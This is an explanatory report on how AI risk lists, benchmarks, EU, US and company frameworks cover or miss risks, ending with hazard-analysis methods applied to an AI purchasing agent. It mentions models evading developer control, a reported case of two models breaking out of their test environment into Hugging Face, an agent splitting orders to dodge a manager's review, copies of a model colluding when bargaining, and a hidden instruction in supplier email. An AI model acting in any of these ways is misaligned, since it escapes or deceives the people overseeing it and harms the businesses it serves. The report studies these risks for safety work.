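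Grading also needs a rule for what counts as addressing a risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts a document that describes oversight arrangements as covering governance failure only if it also explains how those arrangements might fail. Under this rule, if the council's checklist required every supplier to have an AI oversight committee, that requirement alone would not count as coverage of governance failure.

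The second reviewer shows how much the result depends on one person's judgement. Suppose the two reviewers agree on 20 of the 24 categories, or 83 per cent, about whether the checklist names the risk. If each of them answered "yes" for half the categories, they would agree about half the time by luck alone. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.67

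A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The auditor should also examine the four disagreements, which probably come from vague wording in the checklist or the reference list.

Some items in the tool may match nothing on the reference list. The auditor should send these items to whoever maintains the list rather than discard them, because they may be risks that the list is missing.

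### How the MIT team built its list

The MIT repository suits this purpose because its makers compiled it from other people's lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe collecting 17,288 records from academic databases, citations and experts' suggestions. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices which records to show next. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the rest seemed unlikely to be relevant. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts' later suggestions brought the total to 74 by December 2025.

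The team copied each risk as its source presented it. To find categories that would hold all the risks, they first sorted them into a published classification of risks from language models, which had six broad areas. Some risks did not fit, including security weaknesses in AI systems and competition between developers, so the team changed the categories and tried again. This produced the present 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

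The team could then measure each source framework against the pooled list. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported in 2024 that the average framework mentioned 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains then on the list. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned less than 20 per cent, and the most complete mentioned 70 per cent.

The March 2026 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository paper lists 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. The first version had fewer than half as many entries, from 43 frameworks. The team placed 1,506 of the current entries in a subdomain, and the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk. The average framework now covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, which is still about a third, and the fullest covers 20, or 83 per cent.

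A framework can score low for a good reason. One that classifies the risks of language models, for example, can reasonably leave out robots and power stations. The averages are also limited because the frameworks could all score 100 per cent only if they all covered the same subdomains. But the averages do show the danger of copying a single published list. A safety team that started from an average one would begin with about a third of the subdomains that other people had already written down. These figures count any mention of a subdomain, regardless of depth.

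The list has weaknesses as a measure of coverage. A single reviewer sorted each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. They left out non-English documents. They also left out lists that cover only one sector, so a hospital should add a reference list for medicine.

Even the numbering can cause mistakes. In the March 2026 paper, cyberattacks and weapons are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. On the repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the numbers are swapped. An appendix in Hung and colleagues prints the definition of cyberattacks under the heading for fraud, and vice versa. If the language model that sorted their documents worked from the same text, the counts for these two risks may also be swapped. Anyone who uses the list should record its version and refer to categories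 by name.

### Mapping a thousand governance documents

The MIT team has also used its 24 subdomains to measure what laws and policies cover. The documents come from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers chose a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read them after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot. CSET reports that the project had mapped more than 1,000 documents by its April 2026 update.

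The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents covered security weaknesses in AI systems most, followed by governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. AI welfare and rights received the least coverage. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, also ranked near the bottom, as did the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Most of the documents are US federal documents, so the ranking is weak evidence about coverage in the rest of the world.

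The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tended to overstate the coverage of documents that contained governance language, which is worrying because it hides gaps. The error probably affects the governance failure category most, since nearly every AI law contains such language. The bottom of the ranking is more reliable, because the counts there are tiny even though this error would have raised them. After the update, the Initiative was still working on a systematic validation of the mapping and relied on spot-checks in the meantime.

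Hung and colleagues measured breadth and depth separately in 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents from this mapping. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that amount to "good coverage", which requires explicit measures against the risk, typically described in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | With good coverage | Depth |
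|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | none to measure |

The two rankings are quite different. Security has the most mentions, but more than three quarters of them come with no real measures. Few documents mention toxic content, but it has the greatest depth of any risk, even though most of its mentions are brief. A tool's makers could easily report only the first column, and readers would then have to guess the fourth.

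The study also offers a way to judge which gaps matter. In a separate survey, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. Their median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud. But only 20 per cent of the federal documents that deal with AI fraud mention the sector. This may or may not be a serious gap, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that do not mention AI, and banks already have to obey many of those. A comparison with a reference list shows which risks a tool leaves out, but someone still has to check whether anything else covers them.

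The choice of grades also affects the result. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for silence to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight broad areas, 58 per cent of the combinations of document and area scored 0, and another 30 per cent had no more than a mention. Specific provisions appeared in 10 per cent, and provisions backed by enforcement in 2 per cent.

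The top grade, 3, requires audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body, and no voluntary policy earned it on anything. A company could promise to cancel a release if a test went badly and still get a 2. That makes sense for comparing laws, but someone assessing a company's internal tool would learn more from the council auditor's top grade, which requires a threshold that changes a decision. A single average can also mislead. In Franklin's scores, Anthropic's safety framework got 2.3 for alignment and control but 0.3 for economic risks.

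### What 194,955 benchmark questions test

Benchmarks consist of questions rather than promises, so they need a different sort of mapping. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks using a reference list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, taken from the EU's Code of Practice. It then grouped the capabilities and propensities under the four risks that the Code names. The Code does not say which belong to which risk, so the grouping is the researchers' own.

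A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions. To check its work, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The model agreed well with them, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and did better than the two other models tested.

The headline result was very lopsided. "CBRN" in the table stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk | Reported share | Largest component | Questions on the central capability |
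|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Tendency to hallucinate: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
| CBRN | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN knowledge and reasoning: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber capabilities: 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent: 813 | Evading human oversight: 0 |

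Most of the 88.2 per cent consists of questions about social bias and hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact, so the figure doesn't show that companies test thoroughly for manipulation. Many of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The mapping counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, though getting a chemistry question wrong involves no manipulation. The 642 questions about manipulation, persuasion or deception make up about 0.3 per cent of the total, less than the reported shares for cyber offence and loss of control.

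The 88.2 per cent comes from adding up the questions under five labels. One question can have several labels, so the sum may count some questions more than once and is not strictly a share of questions either.

The small figures are also too high. Most of the 813 misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theory, much of it from philosophy exams. Without them, loss of control would have 31 questions. More than half of the CBRN figure comes from one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. The model labeled 1,852 of the benchmark's 2,500 questions as testing for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing for hallucination. The matching counts suggest that the model applied a standard set of labels to the benchmark without judging each question.

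The human check was unlikely to catch mistakes about the rarest subjects, because a sample of 597 from nearly 195,000 questions would probably include none of the 17 about CBRN. If the model had overlooked 200 questions about cyberattacks, the sample would on average have included fewer than one of them. But those 200 would be only 0.1 per cent of the total, so the finding that these benchmarks neglect cyberattacks would stand.

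The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. MMLU supplies 59 per cent of the questions and BBQ, a test for social bias, another 30 per cent. Prandi and colleagues partly correct for this by also averaging each label's share across the six benchmarks, which gives a small benchmark as much weight as a large one. This lowers the share for bias from 29 to 17 per cent, but the share for offensive cyber capabilities is still only 0.02 per cent.

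Averaging cannot make up for tests that the researchers left out. They took five of the six benchmarks from large developers' public documents and added Humanity's Last Exam, which did not appear there. They acknowledge that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo also run more specialised tests for companies, often confidentially. These are the tests most likely to deal with dangerous capabilities. The researchers' own survey also found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio, a public test of biological risks, but it is not one of the six. The study therefore shows that good scores on these six benchmarks are almost no evidence about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, though companies may still test for these risks in other ways. The finding is still useful to a regulator who receives such scores as proof of safety.

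A risk's share of the questions is a poor measure of how deeply it is tested. Adding 195,000 easy trivia questions could halve every other risk's share without making any test worse. 17 well-designed laboratory exercises might reveal more about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon than 10,000 multiple-choice questions. It is better to ask, for each risk, whether at least one test is good enough to change a decision, and to name that test.

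### From counting questions to scoring models

A newer project avoids some of these problems by starting with the four risks and choosing tests for them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. The team used the MIT repository to link each benchmark to a harm, and each harm to one of the four risks. Users can open any score to see which benchmarks contributed to it, and can dispute links that seem weak.

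The dashboard also covers more conditions than a plain benchmark. The team has each item reworded and reframed, and places it in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history. The website can show a model's average score over all these versions or its worst-case score, which counts only the worst result for each item. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all averaged about 72 out of 100, where a higher score is safer, but their worst-case scores were 50, 49 and 36. Across the 18 models, worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points below the averages. Some of this drop is automatic, since the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average, but the differences between models are informative.

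Rewording can change what an item tests, especially for manipulation. A human reviewer judged that 83 per cent of a sample of reworded items still tested the original harm, but only 67 per cent of those about manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues also say their benchmarks cover the four risks unevenly and may miss some harms altogether.

Twenty-one volunteers explored the website and then answered a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The group was small and people were rating their own understanding. Still, it is discouraging that about half were unsure about the limits of a website designed to make its evidence easy to inspect. A short list of untested harms beside each score might help.

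### Full marks against an incomplete list

A tool can score 100 per cent against a reference list and still miss risks that the list omits. In August 2024, a tool that covered all 23 of the MIT subdomains would have had a perfect score. The MIT team later added a 24th subdomain for multi-agent risks. If the tool didn't cover those, it would then have scored 96 per cent without having changed.

When the repository launched, its makers warned that some risks might be missing, as ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported. A second reference list from a different source would help to find some of them, and statistical methods can roughly estimate how many remain. But every reference list consists of risks that somebody has already written down, so even a full score doesn't measure how well a tool covers risks that nobody has recorded.

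## What laws and company frameworks require for unlisted risks

Some laws and standards require AI developers to look for risks that are not on any list. The EU's Code of Practice goes into the most detail. Companies' own safety frameworks contain much less on the subject.

### Four named risks and a search for others

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties concerning these risks. A company that signs agrees to assess each such model before releasing it in the EU. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the assessment.

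Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that the company must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

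Measure 2.1 also requires the company to search for others:

1. It lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. They may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company has to consider research, past incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
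2. It analyses the nature and likely sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. Such a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

Suppose businesses use a new model to negotiate purchases, and it behaves in a way that nobody at the company that developed it has imagined. When the seller's agent is a copy of the same model, the buyer's agent accepts a higher price than it would from another seller. Because thousands of businesses use the model, prices gradually rise across whole industries.

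The search might reveal this risk. The Code gives economic security as an example of what to consider, and lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. A careful team might connect the two and think of having copies of the model bargain with each other, but a hurried team could write "collusion: no evidence" and move on. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations but gives no comparable figure for the search.

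A risk can also drop out at the third step, after the company has found it. Public mental health is another of the Code's examples, so the first list should include harm to the lonely user who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. But people can become dependent on much weaker chatbots, so the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This limit is reasonable for a code about extreme risks, especially where other laws protect consumers, but it means a company can follow the Code faithfully and do nothing about a serious harm.

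The company must describe its search in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. The Code does not expressly ask for a list of the risks the company considered and rejected. Such a list would help the AI Office tell a rejected risk from one the company never thought of.

### What happens to a risk that the search misses

Most of the later duties apply to "each identified systemic risk". For each one, the company must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk's probability and severity, and set criteria for accepting it. If nobody has identified the bargaining problem, the company doesn't have to do any of this for it.

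Measure 3.2 could also reveal unlisted risks, because it requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". However, the stated purpose of the testing is to understand a risk that the company has already identified. Testers studying cyberattacks therefore have little reason to explore behaviour unrelated to computer networks, such as how two copies of the model negotiate a sale.

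If testers notice something odd, the company can take it back to the identification stage, because Measure 2.1 requires the company to consider relevant information about the model. Measure 1.2 also requires a broader or deeper assessment when light tests, monitoring or incidents give the company reason for one. But neither measure specifies who should pass odd observations from the testers to the people who keep the list. OpenAI released its sycophantic update despite some testers' unease, which suggests that companies need to make someone responsible for this.

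Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether each identified risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining tiers of capability that correspond to levels of risk, and these tiers must be measurable. For a risk outside the four named ones, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so a risk that nobody can measure yet can still go through the whole process. This is better than OpenAI's rule of tracking a capability only if it is measurable.

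The company must include a safety margin when it applies these criteria. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk (such as a model that improves after the assessment), errors in the assessment, and protections that fail. The Code does not mention missing risks here, although one of its examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past assessments had missed important risks could use that record to justify a wider margin. But the company applies the margin only to risks it has identified, so extra caution about cyberattacks does little to protect the businesses that are overpaying.

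Measure 4.1 also requires the company to decide whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The Code's glossary does not define that phrase. It could mean the combined risk from everything the company has identified, which may be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable on its own. It could also mean all the systemic risk the model poses, including any the company failed to identify.

The broader reading seems closer to the Code's purpose. Signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and they recognise that precaution is important where the data do not allow a complete assessment. But the narrow reading also fits the words. A company that adopts it could release a model without making any allowance for missing risks, in words or as a number. Collman and colleagues would like companies to make such an allowance.

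The Code lets companies do less work, such as skipping outside evaluation, on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on a given risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher, apart from negligible or harmless increases, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk. The company must also not know of any other difference likely to make the risk materially worse. A model with a new harmful behavior that nobody has noticed could meet both conditions.

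### Reviews and incident reports

Some missed risks will come to light after release. Measure 1.3 requires the company to review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in how the company develops its models, and a change in what a model can do or tends to do. The review must also cover how the company expects to develop its models and how it expects people to use them over the following 12 months.

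Incident reporting is probably the most reliable way for an unanticipated risk to enter the process, because the duty to report depends on the harm, whether or not the company had identified the risk. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement.

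By then the harm has happened, and some harms may not count as serious incidents. Slightly higher prices for thousands of businesses are not obviously "serious harm to property", even if the extra cost adds up to billions of euros.

The regulator also has to hear about the incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A slow rise in prices is much harder to notice than a break-in at a well-known company.

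### Which rules have legal force

The other main rules define the risks they cover in quite different ways.

| Rule | Risks covered | Is there a duty to look for other risks? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security Chapter | Four named systemic risks, and any others the company identifies | Yes, before release and in later assessments | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the legal duties behind it |
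| EU AI Act, Article 9, for high-risk systems | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Yes, using data gathered after sale | Not yet in application |
| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of catastrophic event | No | In force since January 2026 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any risk from AI | Yes, as regular practice | Voluntary |

Companies sign the Code to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, but they can meet those duties in another way. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

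Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Enforcement of the law behind the Code has therefore begun, although a request for information is a much milder measure than a fine.

The AI Office may struggle to judge whether a company's search was good enough. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to monitor the frontier of AI development, and recommended a foresight unit to do it. Without one, the AI Office will depend heavily on companies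 to report new kinds of risk. But it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn of risks that companies have not reported.

#### "Reasonably foreseeable" risks

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks from the system's intended use. They must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any other risks found in data collected after the system goes on sale. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028.

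"Reasonably foreseeable" is a useful standard because it depends on what a competent provider could have anticipated, so failing to think of an obvious risk is no excuse. It also covers many overlooked risks that people outside the company have already described. As public databases such as the MIT repository grow, it should become harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a risk listed in them.

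A provider can't reasonably foresee a risk that nobody has thought of, so Article 9 covers unknown unknowns only through the data gathered after sale. After a harm occurs, courts and regulators will decide whether it was foreseeable, and by then almost everything looks easier to predict. A provider that kept a dated record of its search for risks would be better able to show what it could have known at the time.

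#### California's closed list

SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

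- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose engineers rely on a model's faulty calculations and a bridge collapses, killing 60 people. The harm is large enough, but it fits none of the three categories, so SB 53 did not require the developer to address the risk in its framework. A closed list does make it easier for companies to know what the law requires. Developers must review their frameworks every year, but the legal definition stays the same unless the legislature changes it.

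Penalties may discourage companies from promising more in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises to search for unknown risks and then neglects the search may therefore be liable, a danger it can avoid by never making the promise.

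#### NIST's previously unknown risks

NIST's framework is the only one of the four to refer directly to previously unknown risks. Under item Manage 2.3, organisations follow procedures to respond to and recover from such a risk once they have identified it. Measure 3.1 calls for organisations to have people and methods in place to regularly identify and track unanticipated risks.

Together, these items cover searching for unlisted risks and responding to them. Manage 2.3 is particularly useful because a company can prepare its response without knowing what the risk will be. It can decide in advance who may switch off a product, who must tell customers and how to restore an earlier version. But the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for these procedures, so a company could satisfy the wording with a single paragraph in a manual.

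### What twelve companies had promised

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 10 means it barely acknowledges it, and 100 means it meets the highest standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

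The overall scores, weighted by the importance of each criterion, ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Almost all the companies scored 0 on finding unknown risks, and none scored more than 10. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of risk.

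The companies did better on known risks. OpenAI scored 63 per cent for covering them and Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent. But only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored more than 10 per cent for explaining what they had left out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere excluded radiological risks, nuclear risks and risks from autonomous models because it considered the research immature. This reason resembles the one Anthropic gave earlier for leaving out persuasion, and has the same weakness.

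The study scores only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues excluded this work because they could not tell from the framework whether it was continuing. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. The scores also do not measure how good the promised processes are.

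SaferAI also has an interest in the results. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's researchers, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They describe the criteria as aspirational, so a low score does not mean a company is unusually careless.

These limits affect the overall ranking more than the finding about unknown risks. People could reasonably disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25 or 50 per cent, but they can fairly easily tell whether a framework describes a search for new kinds of risk. The finding needs updating, because the study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework and companies have since revised their policies.

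### What newer frameworks add

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets thresholds for four threats. Two involve AI help with chemical and biological weapons, first for people with basic technical training and second for well-funded teams developing new weapons. The other two are misaligned AI that might carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research.

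Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess overall risk and include the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Publishing the criteria is an improvement for readers, who can dispute a criterion even when they can't see every risk Anthropic considered. However, the policy doesn't require the reports to include a search for new kinds of threat.

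Anthropic pays more attention to unknowns within the threats it already lists. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect is very unlikely, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. These are the right sort of claims for a developer to make and defend, because they are about what its tests may have missed. But they concern one threat, and a company could be right about both and still overlook a danger unrelated to misalignment.

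The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, although the Code requires signatories, including Anthropic, to assess both. Anthropic says it meets legal requirements beyond the policy's scope through separate documents, and it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Someone who reads only the better-known policy could therefore underestimate what the company covers.

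In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to a continual process for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The April 2025 version instead describes a general risk assessment, based on OpenAI's own research and, where appropriate, outside experts, that can lead the company to add a category. This allows OpenAI to add a new risk once somebody has noticed it, but it is a weaker commitment than an explicit search.

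Google DeepMind was the only company in the study to cover all four areas SaferAI suggested: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and AI that automates AI research. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it relies on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". An outsider can't tell from this wording what evidence would make an update necessary, or who would look for it.

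Both companies have signed the Code, so they have agreed to the search in Measure 2.1 whatever their own frameworks contain. They send a description of that search to the AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may therefore never learn how thorough the search was.

### Should the list be short?

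The companies have good reasons for keeping their lists short. Anthropic does not intend its policy to be comprehensive, and wants it to focus on the most important measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Each listed threat requires evaluations, protections and regular reports. A company that did all this for 40 threats would probably handle most of them badly, and its best researchers would have less time to work on the threat of biological weapons.

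A second reason is that some risks are easier to assess than others. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It says this area probably suits current models best and is easier to assess, and that faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats. This is a sensible place to start, though a model's unexpected skill at robotics might go unnoticed for a while.

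The third reason is that companies can add risks later. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, broadened the policy by giving misalignment in high-stakes settings its own entry. Before then, Anthropic had to make a formal case about misalignment only after a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. According to Anthropic's summaries, the April and May 2026 updates clarified or revised existing thresholds and strengthened outside review, but did not add a new kind of threat.

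That change supports the companies' argument, but only for risks that people already know about. Researchers had discussed misalignment for years before Anthropic gave it a separate entry. If nobody has thought of a risk, a company will not add it at the next revision unless a search or an accident reveals it first. Companies can also remove risks from their lists, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Stelling and colleagues found other cases of companies weakening their commitments without clearly explaining why.

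The critics' best answer is that a company can keep a short list and still search widely. The expensive duties can apply to a few severe risks, while a small team looks for others. The search would need no thresholds or protections of its own until it found something. A company could make the commitment in a few sentences:

> Twice a year, people who do not run our regular tests will spend four weeks looking for severe risks that this framework does not name. They will report to the executive who approves releases. Within 60 days, we will publish how many possible risks they found, what we decided about each one, and why, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

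An outsider could check most of this commitment because it gives dates, names a responsible person and requires a published result. It would cost a large AI company very little compared with training a model. Under SB 53, though, a company that adopted it alone could be fined for breaking it, a risk its competitors would not face. Legislators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to make a similar commitment.

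## How to search for risks that are not on the list

Asking staff to name risks missing from the list is a poor way to start the search, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that few remain. Safety engineers instead use methods that lead a team through possibilities it would not have raised unprompted. Testers can also try out the system or study how people use it.

The methods are easiest to compare on a single system. Suppose a furniture maker buys its materials through an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. Every night the agent reads the stock records, emails suppliers for quotes, bargains over prices and places orders. It can place orders of up to €10,000 by itself. For larger orders, a purchasing manager reads a short summary the agent has written, then approves or refuses the order. The company's risk list has three entries: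 fake invoices, orders for the wrong goods and leaks of confidential prices.

### Guidewords: HAZOP and SWIFT

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, begins with a description of how a process should work. The team lists the parameters of the process, which in a chemical plant might be flow, pressure and temperature. It combines each parameter with standard guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination describes a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes and consequences. For the purchasing agent, four of the combinations might produce these entries:

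| Guideword and parameter | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No + order | The agent does not reorder glue | The stock record includes a delivery that never arrived | Production stops |
| More + quantity | The agent buys 500 boxes of screws instead of 500 screws | The supplier changed its unit of sale | The company ties up cash for a year |
| Less + quotes | The agent compares only one quote | Other suppliers reply after the nightly run | The company overpays |
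| More + number of orders | Four orders for €8,000 replace one for €32,000 | Small orders go through faster | The manager no longer sees large purchases |

None of these is on the company's list. The last is the hardest to notice, because each of the four orders is within the agent's limit. The team finds it only if someone has listed "number of orders" as a parameter, since the method checks only listed parameters. Ten parameters and seven guidewords give 70 combinations to work through.

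The Structured What-If Technique, or SWIFT, is looser than HAZOP. A facilitator takes the team through the process and asks "what if" questions, using prompts such as timing and amount. What if the manager is on holiday? What if a supplier goes bankrupt after the agent has paid in advance? What if a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to the agent? A HAZOP team could easily miss the hidden instruction, because it is an attack and not a change in some quantity. But SWIFT depends heavily on who takes part, and a team won't ask about hidden instructions unless one of its members has heard of them.

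Hospitals often use a third method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team divides a system into parts or steps and considers how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For example, the furniture maker's supplier database might hold an old bank account number. FMEA works well for the database but less well for the language model, which has no parts a team could examine in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that the most capable AI systems strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems.

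### Working back from a harm

In a fishbone diagram, the team writes a harm at the head and draws groups of possible causes as the bones. The furniture maker's team might choose the harm "we overpay for materials for a year and do not notice". Under "suppliers", someone writes that sellers use AI agents too. Someone else asks why that would raise prices, and suggests that the seller's agent might be a copy of the company's own. This is the bargaining problem from the last section, in which an agent gives way too easily to a copy of itself.

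A HAZOP team that combined "more" with "price" might also find this problem, but it would be looking at one order at a time, and a price 2 per cent above normal hardly counts as a deviation. A team that starts from a year of overpayment has a reason to explain the small difference.

A fishbone diagram needs a harm to start from, so it cannot help with a harm nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend the technique for highly uncertain situations but not for risks with complex interactions, such as competition between companies. In the example, higher prices this month become the normal prices from which every agent bargains next month. The diagram cannot show this loop because all its causes point one way.

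### Following the controls: STPA

Traditional methods assume that accidents come from failed components or from deviations that lead to failures. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this assumption no longer accounts for enough accidents. Software usually causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe, and rarely by breaking the way a valve does. People supervising automated systems also make mistakes because they are confused about what state the system is in.

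Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands based on its picture of the process, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. If the picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

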